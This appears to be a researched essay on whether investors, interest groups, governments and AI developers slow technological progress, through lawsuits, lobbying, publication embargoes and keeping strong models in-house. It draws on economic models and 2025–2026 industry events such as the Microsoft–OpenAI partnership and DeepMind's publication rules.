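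The timing of the price cut suggests that exclusivity had kept prices up, but it is weak evidence. Reuters' sources said that the companies had finalised the Google deal in May, after months of talks, and that OpenAI *planned* to add the capacity. Microsoft had also publicly loosened its exclusive right in January 2025, keeping only a right of first refusal over new capacity. If exclusivity alone had kept prices up, OpenAI might have cut them sooner. OpenAI also had other reasons to cut prices. Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had been undercutting it for months, and it said that it had found a more efficient way to run the same model.

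The subscribers' most striking claim, that OpenAI had been charging 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors, has even weaker support. The figure of 136 comes from a YouTube commentator who divided the $150 price of OpenAI's o1-pro by the $1.10 price of o3-mini, which is also an OpenAI model. The June price cut was for a third model, o3. The subscribers paid about $20 a month before and after June 2025, so any harm to them had to come from the quality of the service.

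Microsoft's motive is also unclear. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, so a 20% share would have been worth $2.6 billion to Microsoft, on top of what OpenAI paid for computing. Microsoft lost money whenever an OpenAI subscriber left for Google, but it could gain when one moved to Copilot, because it received about $4 of a $20 ChatGPT subscription and up to $30 for Copilot in its Office programs. Restricting OpenAI's computing supply would have been profitable only if enough of its frustrated customers switched to Microsoft.

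Microsoft first responded that the partnership "promotes competition, innovation, and responsible AI development", according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025). That December it asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to private arbitration. In its motions, Microsoft argued that the suit lacked both facts and economic sense, according to Riley (2025) in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*. The subscribers had bought from OpenAI rather than Microsoft, and at a hearing in April 2026 Microsoft's lawyers called their alleged injury indirect and speculative, as Miller (2026) reported in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*.

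In September 2026 the judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Dreid, 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). A dismissal at this stage concerns whether the subscribers have a valid legal claim, and the court has not held a trial on whether Microsoft rationed OpenAI's computing. Internal messages about how Microsoft allocated its chips would be much better evidence of this than the date of a price cut.

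### The clause about artificial general intelligence

The same partnership gave both companies a financial interest in what OpenAI said about its progress. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to press reports quoted in the *Class Action Complaint*, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI once it developed systems with the "capability" to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all, even if it had not yet earned that money.

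OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, or by threatening to, and Microsoft could gain from a late declaration. These motives give OpenAI little reason to build weaker models, but they make it risky for either company to publish a precise account of how far the technology has come, because the other's lawyers could use it.

*Wired* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not published a paper prepared by its staff, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which set out a scale for classifying AI systems. Some of *Wired*'s sources said that specific claims about capability levels could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and that its negotiations with Microsoft were one of the reasons for holding the paper back. Another account was that the paper wasn't technically good enough. OpenAI denied that it had withheld the paper to protect the partnership, and described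 the work as an early attempt at terminology.

The paper existed and OpenAI could have published it, so this is withholding. OpenAI's motive is disputed, and either account is plausible. The public lost a way of describing progress, which matters for safety because governments and outside researchers need an agreed scale to decide when stronger precautions should begin. But many others have proposed such scales, so the loss was probably small.

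A new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2025 made a declaration of AGI much less valuable to OpenAI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

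The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft in the Inflection deal, later said that the earlier contract had prevented this. So the clearest restraint on a developer in the partnership was on Microsoft, the investor, which had accepted it in exchange for access to OpenAI's models.

### Shared investors and suppliers

Microsoft and OpenAI's arrangement is an extreme case of a common one. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that cloud companies required developers to spend part of the investment on the investor's services, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government’s Plans for Google* describes. The staff worried that such terms could make it hard for a developer to change supplier, and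 could give the investor sensitive information and an advantage in chips and training. The report didn't find that any of the partners had slowed a developer down.

Anthropic made the opposite argument a month later. The US Justice Department had won a monopoly case against Google over search and wanted to stop it from owning stakes in AI companies. Google had put about $3 billion into Anthropic, which told the court that ending the relationship would harm competition and give a windfall to larger rivals, including Google itself. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but training a frontier model costs billions, and few investors can supply both the money and the chips. The Justice Department dropped the ban on AI stakes from its proposal in March 2025.

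A fair comparison is with the same developer receiving equally generous funding from an investor with no competing product, but such funding may not have existed when the largest developers needed it.

Some investors own stakes in several competing developers, which economists call common ownership. In the example, somebody who owned both firms would make 60 if the newcomer held back and 40 if it launched, so the owner would prefer the newcomer to wait. Neither firm would have to buy the other. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found a similar pattern among drug start-ups in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*. When one start-up made progress, venture capital firms tended to hold back projects and funding at the lagging competitors they also owned. This can be sensible because it avoids paying twice for the same research.

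Common ownership can also increase innovation. An investor who owns two firms benefits when one learns from the other's discoveries, while an investor who owns only the firm that made the discovery doesn't. In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues found that common ownership was associated with more innovation where this learning was strong relative to competition for customers, and with less where competition was stronger. AI developers copy one another's methods quickly and also sell to the same customers, so theory alone doesn't give a firm prediction.

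A stake in an AI developer doesn't necessarily bring control. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as well, but a small stake doesn't let an investor decide when a company trains its next model. There is no public evidence that a shared investor has told one developer to wait for another.

Suppliers have more direct power, and two events of 2026 show how they could use it. After SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, bought the popular coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Anthropic had done much the same to Windsurf in June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy it. A developer has understandable reasons not to supply a competitor's product, including the risk that the competitor will train on the model's outputs.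 Losing OpenAI's models would make Cursor less useful, but Cursor can offer other models and SpaceX can still train its own, so this is a better example of withholding a model from a rival than of slowing progress at the frontier.

In September, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It promised to leave the site open, and has a good commercial reason to do so, since free models lead more people to buy chips. It is more likely to have an incentive to disadvantage competing chips, which it could do by making models that run well on them harder to find or use. There is no evidence yet that it has done this.

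### Why investors usually want more speed

Shelving depends on the new product mostly taking existing sales. If the product also attracted many new customers, the newcomer might make 40 after costs instead of 15, and it would no longer sell for 35, the most the incumbent would pay. An owner of both firms would also want to launch the product, because the two firms would earn 65 together, compared with 60 if it stayed off the market.

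AI has looked much more like this second market. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company expected it to more than triple in 2025. An investor who slowed such a company to protect an older product would give up a share of that growth and probably send customers to another developer. Microsoft had another reason to hurry, because most of the search profits that a good chatbot threatened were Google's.

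Investors can press for growth even without formal control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back within five days. The board had complained about his candour, so the episode is better evidence of investors' power than of what they wanted done about safety. SoftBank pressed more directly in 2025, with terms that let it halve its planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't finish changing to a more conventional for-profit structure by the end of the year.

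A pension fund with shares across the economy has a financial reason to favour caution, because it would lose money if an AI system seriously damaged banks or power companies, even if the developer's own shares did well. Such a fund might rationally accept slower AI development in exchange for less risk to its other holdings. But it usually has a small stake and little information about what happens inside a developer, and it may have no say at all, as with Anthropic's public shares. The most influential investors tend to be those that have a large stake in one developer's growth or sell it a lot of computing. SpaceX's AI business, for instance, competes with Anthropic but also sells it computing, so cutting off Anthropic's chips would put that income at risk.

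## Political blocking by groups that stand to lose

A group that can't afford to buy a new technology and shelve it may still get the government to forbid it. *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, a short research overview from the University of Exeter, mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, as a case of open conflict. Groups that avoid open conflict usually seek protection from the state. Economists have used such political blocking to explain why many countries keep using poor technology when better technology is available. Their theories differ on who blocks the technology and what those groups fear losing.

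### Innovators who vote against their successors

Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, argue that the people who block a new technology can be the same people who brought in the last one. Their early draft, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), ends somewhat differently but shows how the voting works.

In the draft, people live for three periods, so the population is always one-third young, one-third middle-aged and one-third old. Anyone can be a labourer. To become a manager, a person has to spend two periods learning one technology, and that skill doesn't transfer to managing any other. People can learn an established technology on the job, for a labourer's wage. Those who choose a new one earn nothing until they are old, because nobody can run it yet, but they then manage the most productive technology in the economy.

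The government has only one decision to make, by majority vote: whether the young may start learning the next technology. Suppose the economy has been growing. The votes then divide like this:

- The young vote to allow it, because a better technology raises what they can earn over their lives.
- Middle-aged and old labourers also vote to allow it. Young people who go off to study aren't competing with them for work, so their wages rise.
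- Managers, and people training to be managers, vote for a ban. They earn more when they can hire more young labourers, and every young person who studies the next technology is one fewer to hire.

If each generation has one vote in total and a share *m* of each generation trains for management, then 3 − 2*m* votes favour the new technology and 2*m* oppose it. The technology therefore has a majority only when *m* is below 75%. With *m* at 60%, the vote is 1.8 to 1.2 in favour, and with *m* at 80%, it is 1.6 to 1.4 against.

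This count is only a first approximation, because a ban today changes what the young learn, and so how they will vote later. Krusell and Ríos-Rull computed a small example with nine voters, in which each new technology is more than twice as productive as the last. Of the 28 possible starting distributions of skills, 16 led to permanent stagnation and 12 to permanent growth. A single ban was enough to push the growing economy into permanent stagnation, but the stagnant economy returned to stagnation after allowing one new technology.

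The middle-aged keep the economy stagnant by voting to ban new technology. They have all trained in the old technology, and they would earn slightly more today if some of the young left to study. But they care more about next period, when they will be managers who want plenty of labourers. The ban also means that another generation trains in the old technology and will vote for a ban too.

In the published version, stagnation and growth alternate in a long cycle. Innovators learn a new technology, come to run it and have enough political influence to prohibit the next one. Innovation resumes only as they leave the economy, and the new innovators then have the same reason to block whatever follows.

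The draft assumes that governments can't commit to compensating the losers and that people can't sell their votes. Much of its argument depends on these assumptions, because growth might create enough wealth to compensate every manager with some left over. Where compensation is possible, a group that would otherwise have blocked a technology may accept payment instead.

### Paying the government for a ban

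Unlike voting, which gives everyone the same weight, lobbying favours whoever is better organised. *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) models an economy with many industries, where a better version of each industry's technology arrives every period and costs nothing to adopt. Older workers, whose skills only work with the current version, can offer the government a bribe to ban the new one in their industry.

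These workers can raise money for bribes because their group can bar anyone who doesn't contribute from working in the industry. Younger workers would gain from lower prices, but they can't keep non-contributors from benefiting too, so each waits for the others to contribute and none do. The government cares about national output as well as bribes, and the more corrupt it is, the more industries it protects. It also has to ban imports of the protected goods, since foreign producers with the new technology would otherwise undercut domestic producers using the old one.

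In this model, blocking makes a country poorer but doesn't slow its long-run growth. A protected industry falls one version behind, then catches up when it loses protection. Bridgman and colleagues treat each version as about 20 years of progress and a 50% productivity gain, so even a temporary ban can leave an industry well behind for a long time.

Slower technological progress also leads to more blocking. The country loses much less from a ban on a 10% improvement than on a 50% one, so a smaller bribe can be enough to secure the ban. If this carries over to AI, resistance should be most effective where AI is only slightly better than what it replaces.

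The workers usually gain nothing from their own lobbying, because the government takes the whole increase in their wages as a bribe. They also pay higher prices for the goods of every other protected industry. They would all be better off if they could agree not to lobby, but each group wants protection for its own industry and open markets in the others.

The assumption that supporters of new technology can't organise fits AI poorly. AI's supporters include a few very large companies that each stand to gain billions, so these companies have good reason to lobby even if nobody else contributes. The model in Ottaviano and Bellettini's *Special Interests and Technological Change* may fit better. In it, old people lobby to keep the current technology and young people lobby for a new one.

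### Rulers who fear losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, conclude that groups block technology because they fear losing power, rather than to protect their income. A group powerful enough to stop a change could instead allow it and use its power to take a share of the gains. A group that loses power cannot rely on this, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruler after overthrowing him. They point out that the British landed aristocracy, which kept its political power, supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of land.

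They call this the political replacement effect, after Arrow's argument about monopolists. Suppose an innovation would raise a ruler's income from 100 to 110 but make him more likely to lose office, which would leave him with nothing.

| Ruler | Chance of keeping office if he blocks | Chance if he adopts | Expected income if he blocks | Expected income if he adopts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
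| Very secure | 1.00 | 0.98 | 100 | 107.8 | Adopts |
| Fairly secure | 0.90 | 0.70 | 90 | 77 | Blocks |
| Very insecure | 0.30 | 0.28 | 30 | 30.8 | Adopts |

A ruler benefits from a 10% gain in income as long as he keeps at least 91% of his previous chance of staying in office (100 divided by 110). Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a fairly secure ruler faces the biggest drop in that chance because he depends on an advantage that change can destroy. One of their examples is an army. If a ruler knows that trouble will come from three of his six regions, he can put all his soldiers in those three. Industrialisation creates new centres of unrest in places he can't predict, so he has to spread the same soldiers over all six.

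A very secure ruler can survive the upheaval, while a very insecure one has little advantage to lose and people may remove him for refusing to innovate. In the full model, adopting the innovation can even improve the insecure ruler's chances of staying in power. If an innovation raises output by 10% but destroys 60% of the ruler's advantage, the paper's formula implies that he blocks it when his chance of surviving the change is between about 61% and 91%.

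Income that comes with office but doesn't grow with technology makes blocking more attractive. If each ruler in the table received another 50 from land, the very insecure ruler would expect 45 from blocking and 44.8 from adopting, so he would switch from adopting to blocking. A foreign threat can make blocking less attractive, because a country with backward technology is easier to invade.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised so late. On an index of industrial output per person where Britain in 1900 is 100, Russia stood at 6 and Germany at 8 in 1800. By 1913 Germany had reached 85, Austria-Hungary 32 and Russia 20. The tsar and the Russian elite at first opposed even railways because they feared political upheaval. They changed course after losing the Crimean War, and unrest in the new industrial cities led to the revolution of 1905.

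The story is plausible, but the model is rather easy to fit to history. Nobody measured beforehand how secure these rulers were, so calling the British aristocracy very secure and the Russian monarchy only fairly secure relies partly on hindsight.

### Railways, telephones and rival states

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) looked for evidence of blocking across 20 technologies, 23 industrial countries and more than 200 years. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for a pattern that lobbying should produce.

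They reasoned that lobbying against a new technology is worthwhile only if it is a modest improvement on an older one. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page of text from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and no plausible regulation could have saved the couriers. The telephone was less than three times as fast as the telegraph for comparable tasks, so telegraph companies still had a business that lobbying could protect. If lobbying matters, political systems that make it easy should slow the adoption of technologies like the telephone more than those like the telegraph.

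Comin and Hobijn compared countries by how democratic they were, how effective their courts were, whether the military ruled, and how far other institutions could check the legislature. They controlled for income, schooling and electricity production, and for the usual spread of each technology at each date. As expected, technologies with a close predecessor spread relatively slowly under military rule, under less democratic governments, where courts were weak, and where legislatures faced few checks. The estimated effect was about half as large as the variation in how far these technologies had spread.

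The effect is large, but some of the results are less robust than others. The result for courts disappeared in several checks. When Comin and Hobijn used only changes within countries over time, the results for democracy and military rule fell by about half, while the result for legislatures held up. The study is a better test of whether companies block technology to protect their products than of whether workers block it to protect their jobs, because industrial robots were the only labour-saving technology in the data.

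Their historical cases are harder to interpret. China had only 829 kilometres of railway by 1899. Spain, with about a nineteenth of the area, had passed that length 45 years earlier. Owners of canal boats, and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal, had worked to obstruct China's railways. Japan's telephone use had caught up with France's by the early 1930s, then fell behind under a military government that restricted foreign investment at the request of domestic producers. But Japan was also at war for much of that time, which would have held back telephone use even without lobbying.

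The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that any single society tends to lose its inventiveness as opponents of change gain influence, but that technology kept advancing in Europe because it was divided into many competing states. In a large empire, one court could block an invention everywhere. In Europe, a guild or a king could block it in one place, but the inventor could move, and a neighbour that adopted the invention would grow richer and better armed.

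Acemoglu and Robinson argue that foreign threats make rulers less likely to block new technology. But competition between states was slow to have this effect in Russia, which had powerful neighbours for decades before the Crimean War persuaded its rulers to build railways seriously.

### Who could block AI

Several groups outside the industry have a reason to resist AI and some means of doing so. Most can restrict its use or make it more expensive, but can't stop a developer from training a more capable model.

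Licensed professions have the most direct power over how AI is used, because the law already reserves certain work for them. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy or making treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law, which lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and similar tasks. The law protects therapists' income, but concern for patients could well explain the support too, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone in a crisis. People in Illinois could still discuss their troubles with a general-purpose chatbot, and the law did not stop developers from building better ones.

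Authors and other rights holders have more leverage, because developers need their work to train models. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but not its models. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so the settlement was less than 1% of the company's value.

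The writers accepted compensation and AI development continued, which is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson would expect from people who stand to lose income rather than power. Unions have often sought similar terms. American video-game performers ended a long strike in 2025 with a contract that requires employers to get their consent before using AI to copy their voices or likenesses.

Local opponents of data centres come closer to affecting training, because they can delay the supply of computing power. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre complex called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer responded by pursuing the project outside the city limits with a cooling system that needed less water, and state regulators approved a contract for its power that December.

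They also don't fit the theories especially well, because the residents weren't protecting an older technology. They would have lived with the data centre's drawbacks while most of the benefits went elsewhere. A developer can often solve this by paying more or moving, as in Tucson, but moving takes time, and the delays could add up if many places refused at once.

None of these cases shows that outsiders delayed a frontier model, but the outsiders may have slowed the spread of AI, which matters to anyone whose work or health would benefit from it. Comin and Hobijn's argument suggests that this kind of resistance gets harder as AI improves. A profession can defend itself fairly easily against a system that is a bit cheaper and a bit worse than its members, but it will find this much harder if the system becomes far better and costs almost nothing.

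### Governments that want speed

Governments are the only outside group that could stop frontier training across a whole country, but the most important ones have pushed for more speed. In July 2025 the US government published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, promising to remove regulations and speed up permits for data centres. The following month China's government issued a plan to spread AI through most of the economy, with targets for 2027 and 2030. Each government treats AI as a source of wealth and military power that it can't leave to the other, which is the kind of pressure Mokyr described.

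This push has limits. Also in July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Rivalry between countries has also slowed some developers while speeding up others, because it gives governments a reason to hold back foreign developers. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

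Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that governments could change their minds. Rulers welcome a technology while it makes them richer and leaves their hold on office mostly intact. AI might strengthen that hold, for instance by making surveillance cheaper. If the fairly secure ruler in the table expected AI to raise his chance of staying in office from 0.90 to 0.95, he would have a reason to adopt it besides the money. Mass unemployment, or developers so rich that they rivalled the government, would weaken his hold and give him a reason to oppose AI.

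Rulers can also adopt the technology and remove the part that threatens them, an option the model leaves out. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep the chatbots' output in line with the state's official values. This lets the government promote AI while limiting its use for political criticism.

Competition between states may protect AI against political blocking less reliably than it protected inventions in early modern Europe, where an inventor could choose among dozens of rulers. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, and they depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so a small number of governments could slow AI considerably if they all wanted to.

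Such blocking would not necessarily be bad. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that adopting an innovation costs nothing and always makes the country more productive. A planner who cared only about output would therefore adopt every innovation, so blocking is always inefficient in the model. Those assumptions are a reasonable simplification for railways, but they leave out the possibility that a new technology does serious harm.

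### Whether developers could block what comes next

In Krusell and Ríos-Rull's theory, today's innovators might block progress later. Frontier developers have invested enormous sums in training very large models on very large numbers of chips, and supply contracts like Anthropic's with Amazon commit them to this approach for years. If somebody found a way to build equally capable systems with a hundredth of the computing power, those commitments would become a burden, and the developers would have to compete with many new firms that could now afford to enter.

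A developer in that position would have a motive to ask for a ban on the new method, and might sincerely believe the method was dangerous. Critics such as David Sacks already accuse developers of seeking rules that burden smaller rivals. But the theory is about blocking a new technology, and those rules would mostly restrict other firms' versions of the existing one. There is no clear public case of a frontier developer getting a government to ban a successor to its own technology.

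AI also differs from the theory in ways that make such a ban less likely. The managers in the model can't learn the next technology in time to profit from it, so their only defence is to prohibit it. An AI developer can instead copy a new method or hire the people who invented it. Much of its staff's knowledge of data, testing and large computer systems would probably still be useful. Its chips could often run the new method too, and cheaper training might attract enough new customers to keep them in use.

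The incentive to block also depends on how long the protected asset stays valuable. In Bridgman and colleagues' model, skills stay useful for about 20 years if the government protects them, which leaves plenty of time to organise a lobby and benefit from it. A frontier AI model may lose its lead within months, so a law to protect it could pass only after it was no longer worth protecting. Data centres and long supply contracts last for years, though, and would be worth defending for longer.

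Developers would also need help from more than one government. A national ban works in Bridgman and colleagues' model because the government keeps out foreign goods made with the new technology. Foreign AI is harder to keep out when people can use it over the internet or download an open-weight model. If China allowed the new method, an American ban would leave American developers using the more expensive old one, which would give the US government a reason to reconsider.

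Progress resumes in the 1996 model because the innovators eventually leave the economy. The risk is worse with AI developers because companies don't have to leave. A developer that obtained a ban could defend it for decades, using the profits from the ban to pay for lobbying.

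## Keeping methods secret and the strongest models in-house

A developer can hold back its competitors without government help by not sharing what it has learned. It can keep a training method secret, or keep a model in-house and show the public only what the model has produced.

### Why firms publish, and when they stop

Publishing research gives competitors something for free, so a firm needs a reason to do it. One reason is recruiting, because researchers build their careers on papers and prefer employers who let them publish. Papers also improve a firm's reputation with customers and investors, and outsiders may improve the published method at their own expense. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Five years later, researchers at Stanford published a much faster way to run one of its most computationally demanding steps, which anyone, including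 Google, could use.

Suppose that for some new training method these benefits are worth $30 million if the firm publishes at once, and $20 million if it publishes six months later, when the method is less of a novelty. Rivals would need two months to copy the method from a paper, or eight months to find it by themselves. Until they have it, the method earns the firm extra profit every month. The firm's total gain, in millions of dollars, is then:

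| What the firm does | Method earns $1 million a month | Method earns $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 32 | 50 |
| Publishes after six months | 28 | 100 |
| Never publishes | 8 | 80 |

If the method earns little, the firm does best to publish at once. Google was in roughly this position in 2017, when chatbots were not yet a big business. If the method earns a lot, a six-month embargo is best, because rivals get the method in the eighth month whether the firm publishes late or never, and publishing late still brings the benefits of a paper. But if rivals would need three years to find the method, permanent secrecy is worth $360 million and the embargo only $100 million. A firm that reasons this way will publish what its rivals are about to discover anyway and keep the rest secret.

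The firm could also patent the method, but a patent has to describe the invention, and it is hard to enforce against a rival who uses the method secretly. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories at American manufacturers. On average, the laboratories considered secrecy effective for about half of their new products and processes, and patents effective for about a third of new products and less than a quarter of new processes. A training method is a process that customers never see, so secrecy probably suits AI developers at least as well as it suits manufacturers. The main weakness of secrecy is that researchers who change jobs take what they know with them.

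### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish, citing seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* both relay that article, so they are not independent evidence. Researchers had to wait six months to publish "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Some papers were never approved. Three former researchers said the group was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

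According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. ITdaily reports that the company also acknowledged a change of policy. So there is little dispute that DeepMind tightened its rules.

The evidence that DeepMind withheld papers out of self-interest is stronger than the evidence about Google's unreleased chatbots. The papers existed, DeepMind controlled them, and several insiders described the commercial motive. Danger is also a less convincing explanation here, because a standard six-month wait does little to make an unsafe method safer to publish. The wait makes more sense as a way to keep a lead until rivals have the same method.

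The rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its staff. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and some people left over it. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of these companies' research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Worldwide, DeepMind went from hiring about twelve people for each one who left to hiring about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

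Of those who left DeepMind in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also don't reveal how they train their best models. Staff also mentioned better pay, falling morale and the chance to own shares before a stock-market listing as reasons for leaving. DeepMind probably lost some researchers because of its secrecy, but secrecy drives away fewer researchers as other developers become equally secretive and there are fewer open laboratories to join.

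It is hard to tell whether the embargo gave Google much of a lead. Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models had fallen behind the best American ones, according to Fortune (2026). Google might have fallen further behind without the embargo, or the methods it protected might not have mattered much.

### What developers still disclose

Like DeepMind, other developers have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), the amount of training data or the length of training. Outsiders can still estimate the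 computing power used, but they can learn little about the methods from those estimates.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores also fell for companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, though the new indicators affect these comparisons too. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, while Google lost only 6 and Anthropic 5. Some of the fall is real, since a few companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously made public.

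IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

Counts of published papers are harder to interpret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences with funding from large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release. According to the paper, companies were cutting costs and researchers were increasingly posting their work online instead.

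*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five conferences up to 2024 and also found that the share of papers with industry authors had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers documented their methods better than academic papers did. One suggested reason is that firms publish code and data once these no longer give them an advantage, as the firm in the example would. A count of papers would therefore understate the change, because the missing papers would tend to be the valuable ones.

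### Reasons to keep a model in-house

A model kept in-house can speed up the developer's research and gives rivals nothing to copy, but it earns no revenue. When computing power is scarce, that loss may be smaller because the chips can keep running an older model. For example, a new model might bring in $500 million a month but need chips that currently earn $420 million running an older one. Holding the new model back would then cost $80 million a month. If rivals could use its outputs to take $100 million a month in sales from the developer, the developer would be better off keeping it in-house, even before counting its value for research.

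If the developer then gets enough chips to run both models, holding back the new one costs it $500 million a month, so it should release the model. A shortage of computing power therefore usually explains a temporary delay better than a permanent one. A developer might want to keep a model in-house for much longer if it greatly sped up the company's own research.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Those who expected wider access cited pressure to earn money, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting. Companies could sell a weaker version and keep the full one internal, which would recover much of the revenue lost by withholding it.

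### The gap between internal and public models

In August 2026, Anthropic said it had an unreleased "Model 2" that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos. Anthropic used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell.

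By late November, the insiders who spoke to Mills were describing a much larger gap at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the companies had not stopped releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, a week before Mills's article, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Each release narrows the gap until the company trains a better model.

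The size of the gap between a developer's internal and public models depends on what one compares. An unfinished model may solve harder problems than the public one but be too unreliable for ordinary customers. Safeguards added for release may also make a public model weaker than the internal version of the same model. A fair measurement would give the best internal and public models the same tests on the same date, and report the results with and without safeguards.

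### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The company said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The partners would use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls this the first such delay for a major language model since 2019, when OpenAI initially released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because of fears about misinformation that proved exaggerated.

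Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict Mythos. The model was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was struggling to meet demand for its existing products, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. Restricting access also made it harder for Chinese developers to distil the model. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the warnings were mostly marketing, and whether "most dangerous" was becoming a way of saying "most powerful".

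The partners include Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply wanted to keep the model from its rivals. Anthropic could still have been worried about copying, since a company can monitor 50 known partners much more easily than millions of anonymous users. Marketing might explain the tone of the announcement, but not why Anthropic would turn away paying customers if it had enough chips to serve them.

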